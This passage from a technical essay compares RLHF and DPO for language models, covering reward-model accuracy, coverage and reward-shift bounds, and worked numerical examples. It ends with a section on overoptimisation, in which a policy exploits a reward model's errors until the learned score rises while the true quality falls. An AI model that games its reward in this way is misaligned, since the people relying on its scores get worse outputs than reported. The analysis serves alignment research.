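where the next token yₜ₊₁ comes from the reference model. Shi and colleagues point out that Q therefore mixes people's preferences with the reference model's habits, even when the reward itself has nothing to do with the reference model.

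Suppose that a good answer has a reward of 1, a bad one has 0, and β = 0.5. The reference model is equally likely to begin with A or B. After A it finishes with a good answer 90% of the time, and after B only 20% of the time. If p is the probability of a good finish, then

Q = β · log(1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1))

which gives 0.95 for A and 0.41 for B. The table shows β · log(π_opt/π_ref), the reward that a DPO policy implies, for each part of the answer.

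| Answer | Opening | Ending | Total | Target reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a good ending | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B, then a good ending | −0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A, then a bad ending | 0.20 | −0.95 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B, then a bad ending | −0.34 | −0.41 | −0.75 | 0 |

The totals for good answers are exactly 1 higher than those for bad answers, as they should be. A separate reward model only has to learn this difference, but a DPO policy also has to split each total between the opening and the ending. The correct split depends on how the reference model usually continues after A and after B.

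Reinforcement learning has to find the same policy as offline DPO, but once a reward model is trained, it can be used to score as many new continuations as the developer has the compute to sample, while offline DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Researchers call a separate reward model explicit. They call a DPO policy an implicit reward model, because its probability ratios also serve as a reward. If reward models are easier to learn than policies, explicit reward models should judge new responses better than implicit ones.

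Swamy and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. They also trained an implicit reward model that used the policy's log-probability without a reference model. The explicit model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, followed by the implicit model without a reference, and then the DPO model.

To test whether this advantage extended to new samples, they used best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N responses and a reward model picks the best. They sampled from both the SFT model and the offline DPO policy. As N increased, the ranking of the reward models by the quality of the summaries they picked came to exactly match their ranking by performance on the held-out comparisons. This is good evidence that explicit reward models learned more from these comparisons, but it doesn't show that they did so because the reward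 was simple.

Swamy and colleagues also varied the size of the explicit reward model, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In best-of-N sampling, reward models much smaller than the policy did about as well as those the same size as the policy, and much larger ones gave no clear improvement. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

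I would expect the same result if the number or quality of the comparisons limited all three reward models, so that extra parameters didn't help. The hypothesis is also about the difference between reward models and policies, and this experiment doesn't show how large a policy has to be to make full use of the same comparisons.

### Two-word summaries and ROUGE-L

If online training works better because of a generation-verification gap, its advantage should disappear when the gap is removed. Swamy and colleagues tested this by simplifying the policy's task and, separately, by making the reward more complicated.

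The researchers simplified the policy's task by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. A one-token response requires no planning, so the reward directly gives the value of each token. Two-word summaries are close to this case. GPT-4o wrote pairs of summaries, chose the better one in each pair, and judged the final results on 6,000 posts. One round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy, raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

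One experiment made the reward more complex by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary. A perfect reward model would need to know the reference summary for every post, and a policy with that knowledge could copy it out, so judging summaries is about as hard as writing them. Online DPO did not improve on offline DPO in this experiment. The policy still had room to improve, since a second epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

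The hypothesis predicts both results, and Swamy and colleagues deserve credit for looking for cases in which it could fail. But each test changed more than the generation-verification gap. Shortening the summaries also removes most of the opportunity for errors to compound and greatly reduces the number of plausible responses, so a fixed dataset can cover more of them. Online training might lose its advantage for any of these reasons.

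The ROUGE-L test keeps summaries at their normal length, but the reward model has to predict which words the reference summary contains without seeing it. If it predicted ROUGE-L poorly, its labels would be of little use whichever explanation of RLHF is correct. Ruling this out would require showing that the explicit reward model was reasonably accurate, but no more accurate than the DPO policy.

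The source of the summaries can't easily explain why a round of online DPO after offline DPO didn't help with ROUGE-L. The SFT model wrote the summaries for the training pairs in both this test and the earlier one with GPT-4o's labels, where the extra round did help.

The hypothesis is harder to test by varying the amount of data. With unlimited comparisons, offline training should catch up, because the data would determine the best policy. In the main experiment, however, the difference did not shrink as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have become more complicated as it saw more comparisons while remaining simpler than its optimal policy. That is possible, but then either a constant or a shrinking difference would fit the hypothesis.

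### Verifying without generating

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that explicit reward models are usually more accurate than implicit ones, but dispute that a generation-verification gap is the reason. They prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them.

Suppose that every response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is now exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one. Yet the total probability of a correct response satisfies

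π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) · exp(δ/β)

If the reference model is right once in a billion attempts and δ/β = 3, the new policy ranks every pair correctly but is right only about once in 50 million attempts.

One experiment tested whether a model can learn to check answers without learning to generate them. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Explicit and implicit reward models, both based on Pythia with 1 billion parameters, learned to distinguish valid routes from invalid ones, with accuracies of 98.0% and 99.3% respectively on new examples. When asked to generate routes, the implicit models produced no valid ones.

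This disproves the simplest version of the argument, but I don't think it disproves the Q-function version. When the reference model almost never succeeds, the choice of an early token barely affects its value. In the formula for Q, raising p from one in a billion to one in a hundred million changes Q by about 0.00000003. The policy can leave most of its probabilities unchanged and put nearly all of the reward on the last few tokens, where checking the route is enough. But an SFT model often writes good summaries, so p can differ a lot between openings, and a DPO policy has to learn those differences.

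Razin and colleagues deny only that generation-verification gaps explain the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model. They accept that such gaps may help explain why policies trained with RLHF and DPO perform differently.

### Dependence on exact words

Their own explanation is that implicit reward models rely too much on the exact words in the training responses. Suppose that a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only comparison prefers "Yes" to "No". An explicit reward model computes its score from h, the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. If training adjusts only the final layer, one step on this comparison changes the score of another response in proportion to

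h · (h_yes − h_no)

The representation of "Certainly" is probably closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No", so its score rises, while "Never" is probably closer to "No", so its score falls.

An implicit reward model trained in the same way changes only the output weights for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Certainly" and "Never" may change because probabilities must sum to 1, but they change by the same factor, so the model never learns to rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that with fixed representations and one-token responses, an implicit model's accuracy on words absent from the training responses stays at 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank such words correctly if its representations separate them well.

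In longer responses, an implicit model can learn the opposite of what it should. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of others that could have appeared in its place, including those that mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models were still right every time, but implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

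They then trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, updating the whole network.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
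| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models do better on reworded responses, as expected, but the implicit models are ten points ahead when reward models trained on chat are used to score mathematics and code. So explicit reward models do not always generalise better. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons for this reversal to future research.

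They also found that the reference model did not explain the difference in accuracy. Swamy and colleagues' results only partly agree. Removing the reference model made their implicit models more accurate, but still less accurate than the explicit ones.

Dependence on exact words convincingly explains the paraphrase results, but it has trouble explaining the two-word summaries. Razin and colleagues' proof concerns one-token responses, so if this dependence were the main reason for online training's advantage, the advantage should show up in very short summaries. Instead, it almost disappeared. Perhaps the training pairs already contained most of the words that a two-word summary is likely to use. The ROUGE-L result can't settle the matter, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words and a reward model that ignores wording has no advantage there.

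### Models that are too small and data that is too scarce

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO by whether the reward model or the policy is misspecified, meaning unable to represent what it needs to learn. As the table in the previous section shows, RLHF has the advantage when the policy is too limited, and DPO has it when the reward model is. This could explain Swamy and colleagues' experiment even though it used the same architecture for both models. A policy has to represent the Q-function, so a network large enough to be a good reward model may still be too small to be a good policy.

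Shi and colleagues prove that in this situation online DPO can't always match RLHF, even with accurate labels and a carefully designed way of sampling responses.

They tested the theory on GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They limited the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the true reward was used and the policy was limited, while online DPO did better when the reward model was limited and the policy was fully trainable. These results support the theory but don't show which model is too limited in ordinary RLHF, because the limits were artificial.

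Even when both networks are large enough, DPO may need more comparisons. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A policy must also account for how the first token affects the second, and that can involve all d features. With n comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward is of the order of

k · log d / n for a reward model, and d / n for DPO

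If k = 10 and d = 1,000, the reward model needs about 14 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants. This result comes closest to proving Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, because the reward is simpler than the best policy and takes less data to learn.

However, the reward model achieves this rate only with a method that explicitly limits the number of features, which is usually impractical when there are many. A practical alternative guarantees an error of order √(k · log d / n). The proof that DPO can't do better than d/n applies only when n is at least about d². With a million comparisons in the same example, the practical method's guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's is 0.001, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method, so it would need to favour simple rewards without an explicit constraint, as Swamy and colleagues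 also assume it does.

Some evidence suggests that rewards are simple in this sense. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a good reward model built on fixed features can use only 4.2% to 7.5% of them. In their own experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit ones when data was scarce.

More data should therefore reduce the difference if DPO only learns more slowly, but not if the policy is too small. A policy that is too small more easily explains why the difference stayed constant when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, and why Tang and colleagues found that the difference between online and offline training shrank as policies grew.

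### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

All of these comparisons measure accuracy, but accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the distances between scores matter too. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores when responses come from the current policy:

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

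where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make a response more probable when it scores above average and less probable when it scores below. If nearly all the responses that the policy produces have similar scores, the updates are tiny. For the average reward to rise by a given amount, training needs a time of at least the order of

Var^(−1/3)

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer.

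Suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. People prefer B to A and A to C.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.51 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Inaccurate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.16 |

The accurate model gives nearly the same reward to the two answers that the policy usually produces, so training moves towards B very slowly. The inaccurate model gives much faster progress at first, because its mistakes concern C, which the policy almost never produces. The variance of its rewards is 6,400 times higher, which cuts the minimum training time by a factor of about 19. But if training continues long enough, the policy may start producing C.

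The variance of the reward also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward sometimes gave better results than training on the target reward itself, because the learned reward had a higher variance.

This weakens the link between the accuracy comparisons and the policies developers end up with. It may give explicit reward models a further advantage. In Razin, Lin and colleagues' comparison on chat data, explicit models scored two responses 1.01 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 0.81 for implicit ones.

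However, it can't explain Swamy and colleagues' main result, because their online DPO used only the order of the reward model's scores. Stretching or compressing the scores would have produced the same training pairs.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary how hard an answer is to generate while keeping its length and the method of checking it the same. For example, one task could give two primes and ask for their product, and another could give the product and ask for the primes. Checking takes one multiplication in both tasks, but factorising is harder than multiplying. The numbers should be small enough for the SFT model to succeed sometimes, and padding could make the responses equally long. A program could label as many comparisons as necessary.

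For each task, researchers would train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons. The DPO policy would then generate new responses, and the researchers would run online DPO twice, labelling the responses once with the explicit reward model and once with the DPO policy's implicit reward. If both runs gave the same improvement, it would come from the fresh samples, and it wouldn't matter which kind of reward model was easier to learn.

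If Swamy and colleagues are right, the explicit model's labels should help more in factorisation but not in multiplication, and this advantage should shrink as the number of comparisons grows. If the problem is dependence on exact words, the explicit model should do better in both tasks when the models are trained on digits and tested on numbers written as words. If the policy network is too small, the advantage should remain even with unlimited comparisons but shrink with a larger network.

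The effect of reward variance needs to be tested separately with PPO. Researchers could lower the variance by moving the scores of the policy's most common responses closer together, without changing their order or the overall range of scores. If variance matters, PPO should improve the policy more slowly, while online DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses should be unaffected.

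## How far a policy can move before the reward model becomes unreliable

The earlier condition for beating the demonstrators used the reward model's largest error on any possible response. Its average error on responses like those the labellers saw is a more realistic quantity. Tang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of reward shift, calculate how much that average can grow as the policy moves away from those responses. (This is a different team from the one that compared online and offline training.)

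### The reward-shift bound

As before, D_train is the distribution of prompts and responses that the reward model learned from, and D_θ is the distribution that the current policy produces in use. Let e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r⋆(x, y) be the reward model's error, with both rewards between 0 and 1. RLHF maximises J, the average learned reward minus the KL penalty. Developers would prefer to maximise J⋆, which has the target reward in place of the learned one. The penalty is the same in both, so it cancels:

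J(π) − J⋆(π) = E_θ[e(x, y)]

This is the amount by which the reward model overstates the policy's quality. To relate it to the training data, weight each response by the ratio w = D_θ/D_train:

E_θ[e] = E_train[w · e]

A response that is 80 times as common under the policy as in the training data counts 80 times. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

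|E_train[w · e]| ≤ √E_train[w²] · √E_train[e²]

Call the second factor s. It is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The first factor is the coverage coefficient, written κ here. Since w averages 1 over the training distribution,

E_train[w²] = 1 + E_train[(w − 1)²] = 1 + χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of D_θ from D_train. Therefore

|J(π) − J⋆(π)| ≤ κ · s, with κ = √(1 + χ²)

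If the two distributions are the same, κ is 1. It grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the training data, and it is infinite if the policy ever gives a response that the data could not contain. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't observe s directly, because it depends on the target reward.

### One wrong score

In the three-response example, suppose the reference model generated the training responses and the reward model scores only C incorrectly, giving it 0.9 when its target reward is 0.1. This error of 0.8 affects 1% of the training responses, so s = √(0.01 × 0.8²) = 0.08. With a single prompt, κ² is the sum of π²/π_ref over the three responses.

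| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio w for A | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Ratio w for B | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| Ratio w for C | 3.67 | 80.2 |
| Coverage coefficient κ | 1.06 | 8.03 |
| Bound κ · s | 0.085 | 0.643 |
| True overstatement | 0.029 | 0.642 |

At β = 0.5 the bound is almost three times the true overstatement, and at β = 0.1 the two are almost equal. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when w is proportional to the error, so the bound is tight when the policy has moved towards exactly the responses that the reward model gets wrong. This is nearly the case at β = 0.1, because C accounts for nearly all of κ and all of the error. If the error had been in A's score instead, with s still 0.08, the bound at β = 0.1 would still be 0.643, but the overstatement would be less than 0.006.

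The same average error in a reward model can be nearly harmless or very harmful, depending on which outputs it affects. RLHF tends towards the harmful case because it moves the policy towards outputs the reward model overrates and away from those it underrates.

### What controls the coefficient

For the optimal policy, β limits κ. Assume that the prompts match, so that only the responses differ between D_θ and D_train, and that the reference model wrote the training responses. Then

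w = π_opt/π_ref = exp(r/β)/Z

Learned rewards are at least 0, so Z is at least 1. They are at most 1, so no w exceeds exp(1/β). Averaging w² over the training data is the same as averaging w over the policy's own responses, and an average can't exceed the largest value. This gives

κ² = E_θ[w] ≤ exp(1/β), and therefore κ ≤ exp(1/(2β))

The limit is 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1, far above the example's 1.06 and 8.03. But κ can grow exponentially as β falls. Suppose the reference model gives a response with a learned reward of 1 about once in 22,000 attempts, and all its other responses have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the rare response half the time, and κ is 74, the highest value it can take at this β.

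Collecting new comparisons can keep κ small even when β is small. If a fraction a of the reward model's training responses comes from the current policy, no response can be more than 1/a times as common under the policy as in the data, so κ ≤ 1/√a, which is below 3.2 when a is 10%.

However, s now has to be small on the new mixture of responses. In the example at β = 0.1, a 10% share raises C from 1% to about 9% of the training responses. This raises s from 0.08 to 0.24, where it stays until new comparisons correct C's score. Retraining on those comparisons then changes the optimal policy, which may move towards another response with a mistaken score. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data closer to the policy's own responses, but they don't derive how many comparisons a developer would need.

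Developers usually monitor the KL divergence from the reference model, which is only a partial guide to κ. Because κ ≥ exp(KL/2), a large divergence guarantees a large κ, but κ can also be large when the divergence is small. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, warn that errors can grow exponentially even when the divergence is bounded. Suppose a policy gives one response 10% of the time, the reference model gives it once in 220,000 attempts, and all other responses keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is only 0.9, but κ is 47. The example's policy at β = 0.1 has a much larger divergence, 3.4, but a much smaller κ, 8.

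### Separating prompts from responses

The ratio w is the product of a prompt ratio, ρ/ρ_label, and a response ratio, π/π_ref. For each prompt, Tang and colleagues average the squared response ratio over the reference model's responses, and they replace this average with its largest value over all prompts. What remains depends only on the prompts, so κ splits into two factors:

κ ≤ κ_prompt · κ_policy

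κ_prompt = √E_label[(ρ/ρ_label)²]

κ_policy = the largest value, over prompts, of √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]

Suppose tax law makes up 1% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use. Then κ_prompt = √(0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01), or about 5.0. If every prompt also had the three responses from the example, with β = 0.1, κ would be about 40 and the bound about 3.2. A bound that large is useless, because rewards between 0 and 1 can't be overstated by more than 1.

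Separating the two factors helps with diagnosis, since a higher β can lower κ_policy but has no effect on κ_prompt. However, neither factor measures similarity. A reward model that had learned to check sources on history questions might also judge tax answers well, but κ_prompt would be just as large as if it judged them badly.

### Sampling and clipping errors

The bound so far concerns exact averages. In practice a developer estimates the objective from n prompts with m sampled responses each. Many developers also clip the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), replacing values above τ with τ and values below −τ with −τ, so that a few extreme samples don't dominate the estimate of the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting estimate differs from the target objective J⋆ by at most

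(1 + 2βτ) · (√(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2nm))) + κ · s + β · E_θ[max(|log(π/π_ref)| − τ, 0)]

where L = log(4/δ). The three terms are the sampling error, the reward-shift error and the clipping error.

The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. The inequality applies because clipping keeps each sample's reward minus its penalty within a range of width 1 + 2βτ. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.067. Unlimited responses per prompt would reduce it only to 0.044, because the error from having a limited number of prompts would remain. For a fixed amount of compute, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt if all responses take equal compute and prompts take none. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response,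 the best number is 8^(2/3), or four.

Lowering τ reduces the sampling error but distorts the penalty, and more samples don't remove that distortion. The bound is lowest when clipping affects a fraction 2(√(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2nm))) of the samples, which is 4.4% with these numbers.

This theorem applies to a policy chosen before the developer draws the evaluation prompts. A second theorem covers a policy chosen afterwards, but its sampling term is larger. Picking the best of 100 saved checkpoints on the same prompts raises that term by about half.

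A developer with enough computing power can shrink the sampling and clipping errors as far as necessary. More samples don't reduce the reward-shift error, which is already about ten times the sampling error in the example at β = 0.1. Tang and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how tight their bound is for real language models.

### Why DPO needs wider coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues use coverage to compare RLHF with DPO. They measure it by the largest value of π/π_ref, which is stricter than κ because a single response can make it large. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant for every policy, which requires the reference model to give every response at least a minimum probability. Local coverage requires this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

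DPO can provably fail without global coverage, even when its implicit reward is nearly right on all the responses in the data. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, and the implicit reward, including its constant β · log Z, is 0.05 too low for both. At β = 0.1, each response then has exp(−0.5), or 61%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 39% goes to a third response that the reference model never gives, so the KL divergence is infinite and J⋆ is minus infinity. The DPO loss is unaffected, because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is still correct.

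RLHF can't fail in this way, because it samples from the policy and charges the KL penalty on whatever the policy produces. The optimal policy must do at least as well under the learned objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1,

KL(π_rlhf ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π[r] − E_ref[r])/β ≤ 1/β

The policy therefore stays within a known distance of the reference model, so local coverage is enough. For both DPO and RLHF, Song and colleagues bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible value, J⋆. The bound is on the order of the root-mean-square reward error multiplied by the coverage constant, which is global for DPO and local for RLHF.

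As in Xu and colleagues' example, the infinite result requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which real language models don't produce, so in practice the size of the constants matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, the length limit for the Reddit summaries. Some of them must have a reference probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less, so the global constant is at least 10²⁴⁹ and the guarantee for DPO is useless. For RLHF's optimal policy, the ratio can't exceed exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, which is still large, but a sufficiently accurate reward model could compensate for it.

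The result also depends on Song and colleagues' assumption that learned rewards are bounded, which favours RLHF. The assumption is reasonable because developers commonly clip or normalise these rewards. If a reward model could instead give an unseen response an arbitrarily high score, RLHF would switch to that response and fail as badly as DPO, whose implicit reward has no natural limit. RLHF's advantage therefore comes partly from bounding the reward and partly from sampling.

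### Adding on-policy samples to DPO

Song and colleagues tested this explanation with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). HyPO trains the policy on the fixed comparisons with the DPO loss, but also samples responses from the current policy to penalise its KL divergence from the reference model. It uses no labels for these samples and no reward model, so it isolates the effect of on-policy regularisation fairly well. The table shows averages over three runs on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

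| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also did better than DPO when Song and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

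These gains suggest that DPO regularises too weakly on responses outside its data. However, HyPO also regularises more strongly overall, so a higher β in DPO might have given some of the same benefit.

A policy can improve by moving probability to responses outside the comparisons. Song and colleagues show that DPO can do this while lowering the probability of both responses in a comparison, if the network relates them correctly to a better response. Suppose that labellers compare two responses and prefer the second, whose features lie halfway between those of the first and a third that nobody compared. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in these features, DPO must favour the third over the second by the same margin as the second over the first. With a margin of 1 in log-odds, and a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third, the probabilities become 9%,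 24% and 67%. The policy improves if the third response is the best. Song and colleagues warn that without shared features of this kind, DPO can raise the probability of worse responses instead.

### Whether coverage explains online training's advantage

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap between online and offline training. (Swamy also co-authored the coverage paper.) They give four reasons for thinking it isn't the whole explanation.

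HyPO adds the on-policy penalty that DPO lacks, but its win rate on Reddit summaries is still lower than the one other researchers reported for PPO in a similar setup. This is fairly direct evidence that poor regularisation is not DPO's only problem, because if it were, HyPO should have closed the gap with PPO.

SimPO, an offline method without an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model, performs well on several benchmarks. This shows that good results don't require the penalty, but it is only weak evidence about whether SimPO would match online training. Swamy and colleagues also cite work by Choudhury and Sodhi on tasks where staying close to the reference model isn't particularly useful, and online methods still do better there.

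Their last reason is that their own experiments used the same DPO regulariser for online and offline training. This reason is weaker than it looks, because DPO's regulariser acts only through the responses in the training pairs. In online training from the SFT model, that model wrote every summary, so the regulariser acted on responses much closer to the policy's own than in offline training. This difference would also explain why online training from the SFT model lost most of its advantage when the SFT model wrote the offline pairs too.

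The earlier experiment with shuffled data, which held coverage fixed, is better evidence.

### Generalising from a limited set of prompts

Even with a perfect reward, a policy trained on a limited set of prompts might do badly on new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study this problem by itself. They assume that the trainer has access to the true reward, and that it is a weighted sum of known features:

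r⋆(x, y) = θ⋆ · φ(x, y)

The candidate policies are proportional to π_ref · exp(θ · φ(x, y)), with β folded into the reward, so the best policy has θ = θ⋆. The trainer looks for the θ that maximises the average objective over n prompts.

In this setting the gradient of the training objective is

V(θ) · (θ⋆ − θ)

where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy, averaged over the training prompts. If the prompts make the features vary in every direction, V(θ) is invertible and the gradient is zero only at θ⋆. Li and colleagues prove that with enough prompts this happens with high probability, and training then recovers the true parameters exactly. Such a result is possible only because the reward contains no noise.

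The main result covers prompts that miss some directions. It relies on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained policy's objective on any one prompt can change when a single training prompt is replaced. If replacing any one prompt changes little, the policy can't have fitted the peculiarities of its training set, so its performance on the training prompts is a good guide to its performance on new prompts from the same distribution.

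The bound on this change assumes that every feature vector lies almost entirely in the directions that the training prompts cover, with a remainder of at most order 1/n, where n is the number of training prompts. The gradient of the training objective is zero at a maximum, and replacing one prompt changes it by only about 1/n. Under this assumption, the objectives of two policies with such small gradients differ by at most order n^(−1/2) on every prompt. The bound on the loss relative to the best policy has the same order, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves it. The rate does not depend on the number of features.

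The constants could be large, because they grow as the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of V(θ) shrinks, and a policy that nearly always gives the same response has very little variation in its features. A low β pushes the policy towards this, so it weakens the guarantee here too. For stochastic gradient ascent, the bound reaches order n^(−1/2) only after about n⁴ steps. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, that would be about 10¹⁸ steps, although real training may converge much faster. Li and colleagues' experiments agree with the predicted rate, but they are simulations in up to 32 dimensions and don't involve a language model.

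The last layer of a real reward model computes a weighted sum of features, and Liu and colleagues put the number of features at 4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But reward-model training usually changes the features as well as their weights. Assuming access to the true reward is more serious, because it removes reward-model error completely. In the three-response example, the trainer would know that C's reward was 0.1, and the policy would have no error to exploit. The theorem therefore fits reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers better than it fits RLHF.

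Li and colleagues present their result as theoretical evidence for the success of RLHF. But an error of order n^(−1/2) is common in supervised learning, and Foster and colleagues' bound for SFT on a stochastic expert has the same order. The result is a reason to expect RLHF to generalise to similar prompts, but not to generalise better than SFT.

### When a measured gain is real

The reward-shift bound doesn't compare RLHF with SFT either. It limits the error in one policy's score, while a developer wants to know whether the rise in learned reward since SFT reflects a rise in target reward. A small change to the derivation addresses this directly. If the SFT model wrote the reward model's training responses and the prompts match, the reward model overstates the gain by

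E_θ[e] − E_train[e] = E_train[(w − 1) · e] ≤ χ · sd(e)

where χ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence and sd(e) is the standard deviation of the error on the training distribution. A constant error in every score, which comparisons can't reveal, now has no effect.

In the example, sd(e) is 0.080. At β = 0.5, χ is 0.34 and the learned reward rises by 0.036. Reward-model error can account for at most 0.027 of that rise, so the target reward must rise by at least 0.009. It rises by 0.015. The original bound of 0.085 was too loose to guarantee any improvement. At β = 0.1, the learned reward rises by 0.567, but error could account for as much as 0.634, so improvement is not guaranteed, and the target reward falls.

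The inequality takes the learned gain as an input, so it does not predict that training will produce a gain larger than the possible error. A proof that RLHF beats SFT would have to show that training does.

The inequality may not help at all for real language models. The smallest average KL divergence in Song and colleagues' summarisation results was 27. If a reward model were trained only on the SFT model's summaries, κ for a policy at that distance would be at least exp(13.5), or more than 700,000. To guarantee any gain on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the reward model's error would have to be below about 0.0000014. A reward model trained on human choices is unlikely to come close to this, so developers have to test how much of the learned gain is real.

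## What happens when the policy exploits the reward model's errors

A response can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of response more probable. Early in training, good responses may account for most of the gain in score. Overoptimisation begins when more training still raises the learned reward but no longer raises the target reward.

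The three-response example goes through the whole cycle if, as before, only C's score is wrong (0.9 instead of 0.1).

| | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.22 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 90% | 81% | 60% | 7% |
| Share of B | 9% | 15% | 24% | 13% |
| Share of C | 1% | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Average learned reward | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Average target reward | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

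At first, most of the probability that leaves A goes to B, which starts out nine times as common as C. But C's odds grow faster as β falls, and below β = 0.18 C is more common than B. The target reward peaks at about β = 0.22, and below about β = 0.14 the policy is worse than the reference model.

The turning point follows from a simple rule. If λ = 1/β, differentiating the formula for the optimal policy gives

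d E[r⋆] / dλ = Cov(r, r⋆)

where the covariance is over the policy's own responses. Lowering β therefore helps only while the learned and target rewards rise and fall together on what the policy currently writes. In the example, their correlation is 0.69 on the reference model's responses, zero at the peak, and −0.70 at β = 0.1. A developer who checked the reward model only on samples from the SFT model would see the 0.69.

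### A reward model in place of people

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022 but had rarely measured it, because measuring it takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response in each pair with the higher gold score as preferred. On 90,000 of these labels, they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they optimised policies against these models. They could then compute the gold score of any response.

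They used PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-N sampling, which has a KL divergence from the starting policy of log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

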